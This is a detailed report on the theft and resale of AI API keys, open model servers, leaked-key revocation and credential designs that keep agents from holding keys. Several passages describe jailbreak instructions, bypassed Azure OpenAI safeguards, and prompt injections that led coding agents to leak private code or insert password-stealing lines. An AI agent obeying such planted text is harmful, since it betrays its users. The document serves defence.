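Cohen and Fogel describe a supply chain with three parts. First, bots scan the internet for AI servers that don't require a key. Then, on average two to eight hours after the scan, machines linked to a site named silver.inc test those servers by listing the models, assessing the quality of the answers and trying made-up keys such as "sk-test-1234". Finally, silver.inc sells access to models from more than 30 providers, at discounts Cohen and Fogel put at 40% to 60%, and takes payment in cryptocurrency or through PayPal.

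The 35,000 sessions came from several groups, so they don't measure the size of this business. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign against MCP servers, which Cohen and Fogel couldn't connect to silver.inc. They also report an average of 972 sessions a day, which fits a total of 36 days better than 40.

The decoys are good evidence that silver.inc's operators look for open servers, but they can't show which servers, keys or accounts the marketplace uses to serve its paying customers. For example, an open server running a free model couldn't supply Claude, so the marketplace would need other sources to offer a catalogue of 30 providers.

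### Hacking tools that run on stolen keys

Thieves can also use stolen access to carry out further attacks. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on research by the security company Bitsight, which studied thousands of posts on 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. One seller offered MONST3R-AI, a program that searches computer systems for weaknesses. The buyer enters stolen keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, sets a budget and supplies a list of targets, and the owners of the keys pay for the scans.

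The seller's dashboard showed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight couldn't verify this. Pogorelec writes that the tool bypasses the providers' safety training but doesn't explain how. A stolen key gives access to the same model as a paid one, so the key alone wouldn't bypass that training.

Bitsight also found a rise in forum posts about models such as GLM and DeepSeek, which criminals can download and run on rented servers where no provider monitors their use. If skilled attackers move to these models, they will have less need for stolen keys. But forum posts show what criminals discuss and advertise, so a rise in posts may not mean a rise in attacks.

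Decoy servers provide some direct evidence of how thieves use models. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three operators who used the company's open decoy AI servers as the model behind their own tools between March and May 2026. Two ran automated break-in testing programs, and the third ran OpenAI's Codex agent with instructions designed to stop the model from refusing requests.

### Servers with no lock

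Some thieves don't need a key. Ollama, a free program for running downloadable models on one's own computer, accepts requests only from that computer by default. Changing one setting opens it to the internet, and anyone who finds it can then send it requests.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 open Ollama hosts in 130 countries. This is a running total over 293 days of scans, and 36% of the hosts appeared only once. Many were on home connections, whose addresses can change, so one computer may have counted several times. An earlier one-day count, Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025), gives a better idea of how many servers a thief could use at any moment:

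| What the researchers counted | Hosts |
|---|---|
| Seen at least once in 293 days | 175,108 |
| Persistent core over the same period | About 23,000 |
| Found on one day in September 2025 | 21,100 |
| Left after Censys removed likely decoys | About 10,600 |
| Answered at least one of two test questions | About 1,500 |

A server that didn't answer may have been slow or overloaded, so the last row is probably too low. It is still less than 1% of the first row.

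At the least, an open server lets strangers use computing power that the owner pays for. Most of these servers run fairly small models that anyone can download, so the thief mainly gains the use of the hardware. The thief's requests also run without a provider's monitoring or filters. If the model can call tools, as SentinelLABS found on 48% of hosts, a stranger may be able to use those tools too. A server connected to company documents might also reveal API keys mentioned in them.

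A software flaw can also expose API keys and other users' conversations. According to NewMaxx (2026), researchers at Cyera found that three requests to an unpatched Ollama server could retrieve parts of its memory containing such data. Ollama had fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1 but hadn't marked the release as a security update, so many owners didn't know they needed it.

### An $82,314 bill

Most of the large sums in this field are estimates, but a team of three developers in Mexico was actually billed $82,314.44. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that someone used the team's Google Cloud key to run Gemini 3 Pro's text and image models on 11 and 12 February 2026. The team usually spent about $180 a month on AI.

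The developers deleted the exposed keys, turned off Gemini and asked Google for relief. A Google representative replied that customers are responsible for securing their credentials. The team feared that paying even a third of the bill could bankrupt it. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports that Google had not reduced the charge by 5 March.

The account comes from a Reddit post by one of the developers. Nobody has established how the key leaked. Some commenters suggested that the team had put it in a public repository, but the developers deny knowingly exposing it. Kirk also mentions a software architect who was billed $25,000 and an organisation that was billed nearly $1 million, but names neither.

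### Harm beyond the bill

A thief who uses up an account's quota also locks out its owner. Brucato points out that this can disrupt the owner's business.

The provider also logs a thief's requests, such as requests for help with fraud, under the victim's account. Kirk adds that investigators find it much harder to trace an attack to its source when the attacker used someone else's AI account.

Owners of stolen keys may struggle to prove that they didn't send the thief's prompts. According to its documentation, OAI Reverse Proxy won't use AWS keys from accounts that record prompts. If a relay follows this rule, the owners of the accounts it uses can't later look up what the thief asked. They can still point to unfamiliar network addresses and unusual times, which AWS logs even when an account doesn't record prompts.

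If the provider bans the account for misuse, the victim loses access, while the thief switches to the next key in the pool. Resale can be grounds for a ban even if every request is harmless. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI warns it may suspend accounts for using or reselling its API in countries it doesn't support. A provider that suspects theft has good reason to suspend the account quickly, but this also cuts off the owner's legitimate programs.

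Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in December 2024 and named several alleged members early the next year. It alleges that the group collected customers' leaked credentials for the Azure OpenAI service, bypassed the service's safety measures and sold the altered access to others. Some buyers used it to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Their requests used the credentials of paying customers who had no part in making the images.

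### Spending caps, rate limits and alerts

A hard spending cap disables a key once its charges reach a set amount. The thieves in the Mexican case spent an average of about $1,715 an hour. At that rate, a $500 cap would have stopped them after about 17 minutes, if Google measured spending without delay. Willison argues that model providers need to offer stricter caps, and wants an application to stop working as soon as it reaches its limit.

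A spending cap also blocks the owner's requests once it is reached. If a shop's assistant suddenly becomes popular, the shop could lose it on its busiest day, and a thief can cause the same outage by spending up to the cap. Risking an outage to limit the bill is reasonable for three developers who spend $180 a month, but a hospital might prefer to risk a large bill. A cap also fails if the stolen credential has permission to raise it, as an administrator's cloud credential might.

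A rate limit restricts how much a caller can use per minute. It slows the owner's losses but doesn't cap them, so it mainly gives the owner time to react. In Brucato's calculation, halving the quota would halve the daily cost to $23,040, which is still ruinous for a small firm. Relays can get around rate limits by spreading requests over many accounts. Hou and colleagues found code for choosing or rotating accounts in 19% of the routes they traced, though these routes used free access. Cohen and Fogel recommend rate limits for public chatbots mainly because thieves prefer easier targets, so a limit that protects one owner may send the thief to another.

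An alert warns the owner and leaves the key working. This avoids outages, but someone has to read the alert and act. If an alert had arrived at midnight and gone unread until eight, the delay would have cost the Mexican team nearly $14,000 at the average rate.

Alerts also depend on knowing what normal use looks like, which puts heavy users at a disadvantage. If an alert goes off when daily spending reaches twice the usual amount, a firm that usually spends $6 a day would be alerted to a $6 theft, but one that spends $20,000 could lose almost that much every day without a warning. Theft is hardest to notice when legitimate use is also irregular and nobody pays the bill, as at METR, where a thief used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks.

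Heavy users can detect theft more easily if they give each project its own key and limit, because a thief's requests stand out more against one project's use than against the whole organisation's. They can also watch for requests from a new network address, requests for a model the project has never used, and bursts of invalid requests like the ones Brucato recorded. Any of these can reveal a thief before total spending looks unusual.

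## Why do leaked keys keep working?

Spending caps and alerts limit what a thief can do with a key, but only expiry or revocation makes the key useless. Many leaked keys neither expire nor get revoked. GitGuardian retested secrets that it had found in public GitHub commits and confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% in January 2026.

GitGuardian tests a secret by trying it on the service that issued it, so it needs a separate checker for each service. The 64% therefore leaves out most private keys and most passwords to companies' own systems. Among GitGuardian's customers, 46% of the secrets it rates as critical have no checker. The 64% also leaves out any key that had stopped working before the first test, so GitGuardian's headline wrongly describes it as the share of all secrets leaked in 2022 that still work.

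### Revoked within days or not at all

Owners who revoke a leaked key usually do it quickly. In *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked*, Leon took 10,000 working secrets that appeared on GitHub in the autumn of 2023 and tested each one daily for 31 days. Most of the revocations came in the first three days, and 74% of the secrets still worked at the end. A month of data can't support the "never" in the title, but GitGuardian's share of secrets still working after about four years is only ten points lower, which suggests that owners who don't revoke a key quickly rarely do so later.

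Warnings about leaked keys don't help much. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* (2026) reports more than 22,000 working secrets found in a scan of GitLab and Bitbucket, another code-hosting site. The researchers told the owners and some of the issuers, but 80.9% of the secrets still worked six months later. The figure may be lower for new leaks, because some of these were up to 16 years old, and a key that still works years after it leaked probably has no one managing it.

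### Why owners leave leaked keys alone

Some leaked keys keep working because their owners remove them from the code without revoking them, believing that this fixes the problem. In Leon's data, more than half of the keys that owners had taken down from GitHub still worked. In 33% of the repositories with live secrets, Truffle Security found that the developer had replaced the key with a placeholder in a new commit, which left the original in the history and in any existing forks. Deleting the whole repository can make matters worse, because the owner may no longer be able to see which key to revoke.

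The Hacker News (2025) suggests that the 63.7% of developers who did nothing either don't know about the leak or lack the means or urgency to deal with it. GitGuardian emailed 2.5 million alerts to commit authors in 2025, but an alert reaches the right person only if the author still reads that address and is still responsible for the key. Truffle Security adds that the developer who leaked a key often lacks permission to revoke it.

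A joint study by GitGuardian and Google shows that whether a leak gets fixed can depend on whom the finder tells. The study matched leaked private keys to the certificates that prove a website's identity, and about 2,600 of those certificates were still valid in September 2025. GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 affected organisations, and fewer than 10% responded. It then contacted the certificate authorities, which issue the certificates, and they revoked all of the valid ones.

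Owners who do know about a leak may leave the key active for fear of breaking something. The same key may sit in a build system, several repositories, a container image and a supplier's settings, and revoking it stops all of them at once. According to GitGuardian, many teams choose to "do nothing" because that breaks nothing. Revoking the key would mean accepting a certain, immediate outage to prevent a theft that may never happen. This is GitGuardian's interpretation, since testing can show that a key works but not why its owner left it active.

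### The CISA leak

In November 2025 an employee of Nightwing, a contractor for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), created a public GitHub repository named "Private-CISA". KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that it contained administrator keys to three accounts on GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for US government work, and plain-text passwords for dozens of internal systems. The employee had switched off the GitHub setting that blocks commits containing secrets. Philippe Caturegli, a security consultant who examined the files, suspects that the employee was using GitHub to copy work between an office laptop and a home computer.

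The repository was public for about six months, but some of its contents were newer. Dylan Ayrey, the creator of TruffleHog, told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the worst exposure seemed to date from late April 2026. The discovery and the response took place in May:

- By 13 May, GitGuardian's automatic system had sent nine emails to the author of the commits.
- On 14 May, GitGuardian's researcher Guillaume Valadon examined the repository, which looked so bad that he first took it for a hoax. He reported it to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, and received only an automatic acknowledgement.
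- On 15 May, Valadon contacted the journalist Brian Krebs and also reached CISA directly. The repository went offline that evening.
- The AWS keys kept working for about another 48 hours.
- On 20 May, a private key for a GitHub app still worked. It let its holder read all the code in one of CISA's GitHub organisations and change the settings of every repository there.
- On 21 May, that key had stopped working, but some tokens for other companies' services had not.

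KrebsOnSecurity later reported that CISA had ignored the nine emails. But according to the timeline in GitGuardian (2026), the emails went to the commit author, who was using a personal account, so the agency itself may have heard nothing before 15 May.

Once CISA knew about the leak, it still had to work out what to revoke and how. In its own review, CISA admits that it had no plan for a leak on GitHub or in the cloud and had to write one during the response. It also says that its connections with federal and industry partners slowed the rotation. Truffle Security's *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live* counts more than ten different rotation procedures across at least six suppliers. The GitHub app key was easy to overlook because scanners label it only as a private key. To learn what it opened, someone had to combine it with an ID number from another file.

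CISA concluded from its logs that the leak exposed no customer or mission data and that the leaked credentials "were not used outside" its environments. However, two outsiders confirmed that some of them could be used to log in. Caturegli tested the AWS keys, and Truffle Security tested the GitHub key. After the repository went offline, Truffle Security also reconstructed it from GitHub's public records, and a thief could have done the same.

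### What automatic defences do

GitHub's defences against leaked keys work in four steps:

1. Before a commit reaches GitHub, push protection searches it for strings in known key formats and blocks the upload if it finds one. The programmer can override the block, in which case GitHub alerts the repository's owners.
2. Once a commit is public, GitHub scans it again. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists 532 formats that belong to particular services. If the issuer of a key has joined GitHub's partner programme, GitHub reports the key directly to the issuer.
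3. The issuer decides what to do. It may revoke the key, restrict it or only tell the owner. The email service Resend, for example, keeps open the choice between revoking a key and notifying administrators, according to GitHub's *Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring* (2026). AWS restricts a reported key but doesn't revoke it, and in Codatus's experiment even the restriction took 4.5 to 9 hours.
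4. If the issuer revokes the key, its servers stop accepting it.

Any of these steps can miss a key. Push protection covers only the newest formats that GitHub can recognise with confidence, so older keys may pass. New AI companies also have to wait for GitHub to cover their key formats. GitHub (2025) announced coverage of DeepSeek's format that October, apparently only for alerts to repository owners. GitGuardian cites the DeepSeek keys leaked that year as an example of this delay.

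Other sites scan less for leaked keys than GitHub does. GitLab's scanning is off by default, and Bitbucket has none for repositories on its cloud service. Truffle Security found that AWS keys on GitHub were about four times as likely to be revoked as keys on the other two sites. Thieves also seem to search GitLab and Bitbucket less. When Truffle Security planted an AWS key on each site, it recorded 43 uses in the first hour on GitHub, two on GitLab and none on Bitbucket in 48 hours, though one key per site is a very small test.

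A deleted key can keep working for longer than its owner expects. Leon, in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, created and deleted ten Google keys and kept sending requests with each until none succeeded. The keys worked for between about 8 and 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of around 16. Google's servers register the deletion at different times, so a thief who keeps trying may reach one that still accepts the key. Google tells owners on the deletion screen that the key can no longer be used. The newer Gemini keys stopped working in about a minute and service account keys in about five seconds, so Google's size doesn't make the delay unavoidable. Google closed Leon's report without a fix.

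Owners can also automate revocation themselves if the issuer lets a program revoke keys. In a Truffle Security demonstration, an automated job found a GitHub token in a new commit and revoked it 12 seconds after the upload. That was sooner than any stranger tried a planted key in the company's test.

### AI providers that revoke leaked keys

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, the developer of Grok, all disable leaked keys automatically. OpenAI joined GitHub's programme in 2021, when GitHub (2021) reported that it took "just a few seconds" from scanning a key to disabling it. Anthropic joined in August 2024. According to its *API Key Best Practices*, Anthropic deactivates any Claude key that GitHub reports from a public repository, and it emails the user. xAI has the same arrangement. OpenAI also disables keys that it detects anywhere on the public internet or inside an app in an app store.

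Bitdefender reports that Google also blocks Gemini access for keys it knows have leaked. According to Truffle Security (2026), the keys that replace the old shared type have built-in, fast enforcement against leaks.

All of these measures depend on someone finding the key. OpenAI keys were among the secrets that still worked after six months on GitLab and Bitbucket, and Demir and colleagues found others on public web pages. But a key may never appear anywhere scanners cover if malware copies it from a laptop or an agent reveals it to a visitor, as happened at METR.

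### How long a thief has

The time a thief can use a leaked key follows from two of the quantities that decide the harm of a leak:

time available to a thief = exposure window − time to first use

A negative result means the key stopped working before anyone tried it. The table gives the result for three credentials. The ten-second figure comes from hrbrmstr's decoys, and the six-minute figure comes from Codatus's experiment on GitHub.

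| Credential | First use after 10 seconds | First use after 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Key revoked after 9 hours | 8 h 59 min 50 s | 8 h 54 min |
| Key unnoticed for three weeks | 20 days 23 h 59 min 50 s | 20 days 23 h 54 min |
| Token that expires after 15 minutes | 14 min 50 s | 9 min |

The thief's speed hardly matters for the two long-lived keys. A six-minute delay uses up about 1% of the nine hours and almost none of the three weeks, but 40% of the token's 15 minutes.

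At $1,715 an hour, the average rate in the Mexican Gemini case, the nine-hour key would cost its owner about $15,000 and the three-week key about $864,000, if no quota or cap limited the charges. The token would cost about $257 to $424.

These figures assume that the token leaks the moment it is issued. If it is equally likely to leak at any point in its 15-minute lifetime, a thief who needs six minutes to start using it arrives too late 40% of the time and averages 2.7 minutes of access across all leaks. A thief who needs ten seconds almost always gets in and averages more than seven minutes.

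Short lifetimes limit the damage from a leak but don't prevent the first use. If the stolen credential has permission to create others, a single use may be enough to get one that lasts longer. Leon cites the researcher Eduard Agavriloae, who found that AWS accepted deleted keys for about four seconds, long enough to create new credentials.

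## How can an agent use a service without holding its key?

Besides making credentials expire sooner, an owner can ensure that the agent holds no credential a thief could use on its own. A separate program can hold the key, or a service can issue a token that works only with a private key that the agent's software can use but not copy.

Suppose Maya asks a coding agent to fix a bug in her company's website and open a pull request. Today, the agent typically takes Maya's personal access token from an environment variable and sends it with its request to the code host, the site that stores the repository. The code host can't distinguish the agent from Maya. The token may give access to all her repositories, and anyone who copies it can use it from any machine. This example assumes that the code host supports all the mechanisms below, though real ones may not.

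### A broker outside the sandbox

A credential broker is a separate program that holds the real key and adds it to approved requests. The agent runs in a sandbox that doesn't contain the key and that can reach the network only through the broker. Opening the pull request then takes four steps:

1. The agent sends the broker its request, with no key in it.
2. The broker compares the request with its rules, which might allow requests only to the code host.
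3. The broker adds Maya's token and forwards the request.
4. The code host opens the pull request, and the broker passes the reply to the agent.

An agent that holds no key can't be tricked into revealing one by a stranger or a planted instruction. This protection works only if the broker decides which key goes to which address. Otherwise, an attacker could get the agent to have the key sent to the attacker's own server. The broker also has to run where the agent can't read its files or memory, such as on another machine. Attackers on Wiz's decoy servers read a gateway's master key from the memory of the running program.

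Aembit, which sells a broker, describes how its software intercepts a program's request to OpenAI, obtains a short-lived token and inserts it into the request. The program needs no changes. An AI gateway is also a broker for model keys, and anyone who can send it requests can use those keys without seeing them.

A broker would have stopped the attacker in the METR incident from copying the key. Because the attacker could run commands on the server, they could still have sent model requests through the broker. But those requests would all have passed through a program that METR controlled, so METR could have counted and limited them.

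The broker's own keys are usually still bearer tokens, as Ganesan points out, so a thief who breaks into the broker can use them anywhere. Brokers also have no common standard, so each one has to support each service separately.

### Workload identity

Workload identity replaces the stored key with a signed token from the platform that runs the program, such as a cloud provider or GitHub Actions. The token identifies the account or repository the program belongs to, which the platform can confirm because it started the program.

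Maya's agent needs access to its model as well as to the code host. Suppose it runs as a GitHub Actions job and uses an OpenAI model. According to OpenAI's *Workload identity federation*, an administrator first tells OpenAI which platform to trust, which of the platform's tokens to accept, and which service account they may use. Each time the job runs:

1. GitHub gives the job a short-lived signed token that states its repository and branch.
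2. The job sends this token to OpenAI.
3. OpenAI checks the signature, the issuer, the expiry time and the audience (the service that the token is meant for). It then compares the other fields with the administrator's rule.
4. OpenAI returns a short-lived access token for the service account, which the job uses in place of an API key.

The rule determines how much protection this gives. OpenAI's example accepts jobs only from the main branch of one repository. A rule that accepted every branch would also accept jobs from old, forgotten ones, like the branch that let attackers into Nx. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* adds that the arrangement is only as secure as the platform that signs the tokens. An attacker who can run jobs in Maya's repository can get tokens the same way her agent does.

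OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced workload identity in 2026:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Available since | 26 May 2026 | 17 June 2026 |
| Longest token lifetime | 1 hour | 24 hours (1 hour by default) |
| Can the token outlive the platform's token? | No | Yes, but only up to twice the time that the platform's token had left, or one minute if that is longer |
| Coding agent | Codex, in beta | Claude Code |
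| Managing the organisation's account | Still needs an admin API key | Covered |

The dates come from OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) and Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). Google Cloud has a similar arrangement for programs that run on AWS or Azure. Its *Configure Workload Identity Federation with AWS or Azure VMs* explains that one method for AWS programs relies on GetCallerIdentity, a request that thieves also use to test stolen keys. Some smaller platforms also confirm the identity of the programs they run. Render's *Managed OIDC now supports Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) announced this for customers on its Pro plan and above.

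The access tokens are still bearer tokens. In an attack like Comment and Control, a hijacked agent could post its OpenAI token in a public comment, and a stranger could use it for up to an hour. The agent may also be able to read the platform's token, which programs often keep in a file. Until the platform's token expired, a thief who copied it and the account IDs stored nearby could exchange it for an access token. An attacker who can keep running commands in the agent's environment can fetch new tokens indefinitely.

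Old API keys also keep working alongside the new tokens until someone revokes them. If Anthropic's software finds an API key in the environment, it uses that key and ignores workload identity without a warning, so a team could think it had switched while its agents still used the old key. Anthropic tells customers to remove the key everywhere, check which credential the program now uses, and then revoke the key.

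Workload identity suits cloud servers better than laptops, because on a laptop no outside platform starts the program. It also identifies only the program. Ganesan notes that it has no place for a human approver, so it wouldn't show the code host that the agent was working for Maya.

### A token for the user and the agent

OAuth token exchange can produce a token that identifies both Maya and her agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) describes two ways for one party to act for another. In impersonation, the agent gets a token that identifies only Maya, so the service can't tell them apart. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token shows that it is acting for Maya.

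For the pull request, delegation works like this:

1. Maya logs in, which produces a token that represents her. The standard calls this the subject token.
2. The agent has a token of its own, called the actor token. Its platform could issue this through workload identity.
3. The agent's software sends both tokens to the authorization server and asks for a new token for the code host, with permission to open a pull request.
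4. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Maya. Her token can include a field that lists who may.
5. The server issues a new token with Maya as the user and the agent as the actor.

A request without an actor token can only result in impersonation. OpenAI's workload identity uses the same request format without an actor token and returns a token that represents a service account.

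A broker is a good place to make the exchange, because the request contains Maya's own login token. If the agent made the exchange itself, an attacker who took over the agent could steal that broader token. Jones and colleagues also warn that if the authorization server doesn't check which program is making the request, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

An agent may pass part of its work to a second agent, which then makes its own token exchange. The new token can list the first agent as an earlier actor, but the standard requires services to treat earlier actors only as a record and to base their decisions on the user and the current actor. A service therefore can't refuse a request because an earlier agent in the chain is untrusted. The exchange also creates no lasting link between the old and new tokens, so revoking Maya's login token doesn't necessarily revoke the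 tokens her agents got with it.

Companies currently use their own conventions to record which registered application, user and agent are involved in a request, according to McGuinness (2026). *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness's draft standard, proposes a separate field for each of the three.

### Tokens that work only with a private key

To use a sender-constrained token, the agent's software creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and signs with it, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token.

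*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, describes one way to use such a token. The software signs a new proof for every request, covering the type of request, the address it goes to, the time, a unique ID and a fingerprint of the token. A thief who copies only the token can't produce a valid proof. A thief who also copies a proof can use it only at the same address and only until the server stops accepting it, usually within seconds or minutes. The server can also remember the ID and refuse to accept it twice.

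Mutual TLS uses the web's normal encryption system instead of a separate proof. When a browser opens a secure connection, usually only the website proves its identity with a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client does too. In *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the client's certificate into the token. The service rejects the token if it arrives over a connection that uses a different client certificate.

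OpenAI offers a partial version of this. A program can use a certificate to get its access token, and it must then present an accepted certificate with every request. OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* explains that OpenAI checks the token and the certificate separately and doesn't bind them together. A thief with the token would therefore need an accepted certificate, but not necessarily the one used to obtain the token.

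Secure hardware, such as the security chip in a laptop, can keep malware from copying the private key but not from using it. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that malicious code inside the client can sign proofs while the client is online and send them to the attacker, who can use them from another machine. The code can also sign proofs with future dates for later use. A server can block those future-dated proofs by requiring each proof to contain an unpredictable value that the server supplied recently.

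The service also has to check the binding. A service that doesn't support DPoP would probably accept a DPoP token as an ordinary bearer token.

### What the code host checks

With token exchange and DPoP together, the token for Maya's pull request might contain these fields:

```
{
  "iss": "login.code.example",
  "sub": "maya@shop.example",
  "act": { "sub": "website-agent" },
  "aud": "api.code.example",
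  "scope": "pull-requests:create",
  "exp": 1796472900,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "<fingerprint of the agent's public key>" }
}
```

The authorization server signs the token, so changing any field would make the signature invalid. The code host checks each field before it opens the pull request:

| Field | Meaning | Check |
|---|---|---|
| iss | Issuer of the token | The code host trusts this issuer, and the signature is valid |
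| sub | User | Maya may open pull requests in this repository |
| act | Agent | This agent may act for Maya |
| aud | Audience | The token is for this code host |
| scope | Permitted actions | They include opening a pull request |
| exp | Expiry, here 12:15 UTC on 5 December 2026 | That time has not passed |
| cnf | Bound key | The same key signed the proof that came with the request |

The code host also checks that the proof is recent and that it matches the token and the request's type and address. With mutual TLS, the last field holds the fingerprint of a certificate instead, and there is no separate proof.

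### What MCP requires

Maya's agent might reach the code host through an MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the 28 July version of the specification, makes authorization optional. Servers that an agent reaches over the web should follow the specification's OAuth rules. Servers that run on the user's own machine and exchange text directly with the agent's software should take credentials from their environment. The standard therefore still leaves local servers' keys where an agent or a malicious skill can read them.

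When the agent's software requests a token, it must name the MCP server the token is for, called the audience. A web server that follows the rules must check the audience and reject tokens issued for any other service. Without this check, a dishonest MCP server could take a token that Maya's agent sent it and use it at another server.

The server also must not pass the agent's token on to other services. If it has to call another service to open the pull request, it needs a separate token, which it could get through token exchange. Jones and colleagues give an example in which a service trades the token it received for one that is valid at a second service for one minute.

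The specification also helps agents ask for less access. If the software sends a request without a token, the server can reply with the scope the request needs. If a later action needs more, the server can refuse with a 403 error that lists the missing scope, and the software can ask Maya to approve it. The tokens are bearer tokens, since the core specification doesn't require DPoP or mutual TLS.

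Under the core rules, each employee has to approve each MCP server separately. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that constant prompts lead people to approve requests without reading them. An extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the system its staff use to log in to work software. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes the steps:

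1. Maya logs in through her company's identity provider, which gives the agent's software a token that identifies her.
2. The software asks the identity provider for permission to use the code host's MCP server.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy, such as which teams may use that server, and returns a signed grant.
4. The software exchanges the grant for an access token at the MCP server's own authorization server.

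Maya doesn't see a separate approval screen for each server, and an administrator can end her access to all of them in one place. According to the guide, this takes effect immediately. That is clearly true of new tokens, but a token that a server has already issued may keep working until it expires, unless the server is also notified of the change.

The extension became stable in June 2026, according to WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026). Okta was the first supported identity provider, and Anthropic's Claude products and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code were the first agent software to adopt it. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) also list seven supporting services, including Atlassian and Figma. The extension is off by default and works only if the company's identity provider, the agent's software and the MCP server all support it.

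Enterprise sign-on gives a company more control over which services an agent can reach, but doesn't protect the token once the agent has it. Ganesan notes that the grant depends on the user's login and contains no evidence of where the agent keeps its key or what software it is running.

### The Agent Authenticator proposal

Ganesan proposes combining several of these mechanisms in a design called the Agent Authenticator, published in November 2026. It starts from four kinds of failure in the incidents that Ganesan reviewed:

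- **Ambient bearer secrets:** the agent and the programs around it can read credentials that work from anywhere.
- **In-agent controls:** safeguards run inside the agent, so text that takes over the agent can also turn them off.
- **Over-broad scope:** credentials permit more than the task needs and last longer.
- **Missing attribution:** services can't distinguish an agent's actions from its user's, and nothing connects an action to the person who authorized it.

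Each existing mechanism addresses some of these, but Ganesan finds that none addresses all four. For example, a broker helps with the first and token exchange with the last.

The design adapts passkeys, which people use in place of passwords. A passkey is a private key on a phone or laptop that works for only one website, and the browser checks which website is asking. This protects people from fake login pages, but an agent can't use a passkey alone because a person has to approve every login. In the Agent Authenticator, a separate program outside the agent's control holds the agent's keys. Maya's pull request would work like this:

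1. The authenticator creates a key for this agent and this code host in the laptop's secure hardware.
2. Maya uses her own passkey to sign a mandate, which states the services and actions the agent may use, the expiry date and any actions that need her approval each time.
3. When the agent asks to open the pull request, the software that runs it reads the code host's address from the live connection. The model can't supply a false one.
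4. The authenticator checks the mandate. If the action needs approval, it sends a summary to Maya's phone, and her approval covers only that action.
5. The authenticator signs the request, and the code host checks the signature and the mandate. The code host then issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key.

Each signature includes a counter that must increase, so a repeated number suggests that someone has copied the key. The authenticator also keeps a signed log in which each entry depends on the one before it, so later changes are detectable. The agent can pass work to a second agent only with permissions equal to or narrower than its own.

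Ganesan judges from incident reports, not tests, that the design would have blocked Comment and Control, the Nx theft and the Shai-Hulud worm, and would have limited the damage in two other incidents. For Nx, Ganesan assumes that every credential on the machine was in the authenticator. The Nx malware also took ".env" files and cryptocurrency wallets, and the authenticator would protect their contents only if the services behind them adopted the design.

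Nobody has built the full system. Ganesan hasn't measured its speed or ease of use, or formally proved its security. Most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature, so the authenticator relies on a software check that an attacker with administrator access can defeat. Ganesan also doesn't know whether people would read the approval requests carefully.

### What each mechanism stops

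The table compares each mechanism to an ordinary API key in the agent's environment. "Stolen file" means that a thief copies files the agent can read, not files from the broker or authenticator. The private keys for the sender-constrained tokens are in secure hardware.

| Mechanism | Stolen file | Agent asked for its key | Malicious skill | Reuse from another machine | Misuse within granted permissions |
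|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API key | No protection | No protection | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Credential broker | Stops theft | Stops theft | Stops copying but not use | Stops it, unless the thief can reach the broker | No protection |
| Workload identity | Limits the time | Limits the time | Limits the time per token | Limits the time | No protection |
| Token exchange | Limits time and scope | Limits time and scope | Limits time and scope per token | Limits time and scope | Records the agent |
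| DPoP or mutual TLS | Makes the token useless alone | Makes the token useless alone | Stops copying of the private key but not its use | Stops it, unless code on the first machine helps | No protection |
| Agent Authenticator (design only) | Stops theft | Stops theft | Limits use to the mandate | Stops it, unless code on the first machine helps | Limits and records it |

A malicious skill is harder to defend against than a stolen file because it runs alongside the agent. It can send requests through the same broker and may be able to use the same private key. These mechanisms stop it from copying a long-lived key for later use, so removing the skill ends its access once any remaining tokens expire.

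None of the mechanisms stops an agent from misusing permissions it has. Suppose a bug report contains hidden text that tells Maya's agent to add a line to the login page that sends passwords to a stranger. The agent puts this line in its pull request. The request passes all the code host's checks because it comes from the right agent, on the right machine, acting for the right user, within the token's scope and before the token expires.

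A credential can establish who is making a request and what they may do, but not why an agent chose an action. A DPoP signature doesn't cover the content of the pull request, and even if it did, it would only confirm that the agent sent the malicious line.

In a 2025 incident, a GitHub token gave an agent access to every repository its user could reach. According to Ganesan, a malicious bug report in a public repository led the agent to copy material from private repositories into a pull request that anyone could read. Because the token was valid and permitted these actions, storing it more securely could not have prevented the leak, but narrower permissions or a person's approval could have.

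### What each mechanism costs to run

A broker is one more program to maintain, and every agent that depends on it stops working if it fails. It also holds many keys in one place, so it needs stronger protection than the agents do.

Workload identity needs no extra server, but someone has to write and review a rule for each program. It also doesn't remove every key. A company that automates how it manages its OpenAI account still needs an admin key, which is one of its most powerful keys.

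Token exchange requires an authorization server that the code host trusts, and an extra request each time the agent needs a new token. DPoP requires a newly signed proof for every request, including retries after a network error. The server may have to store recent proofs, and its clock must roughly match the agent's.

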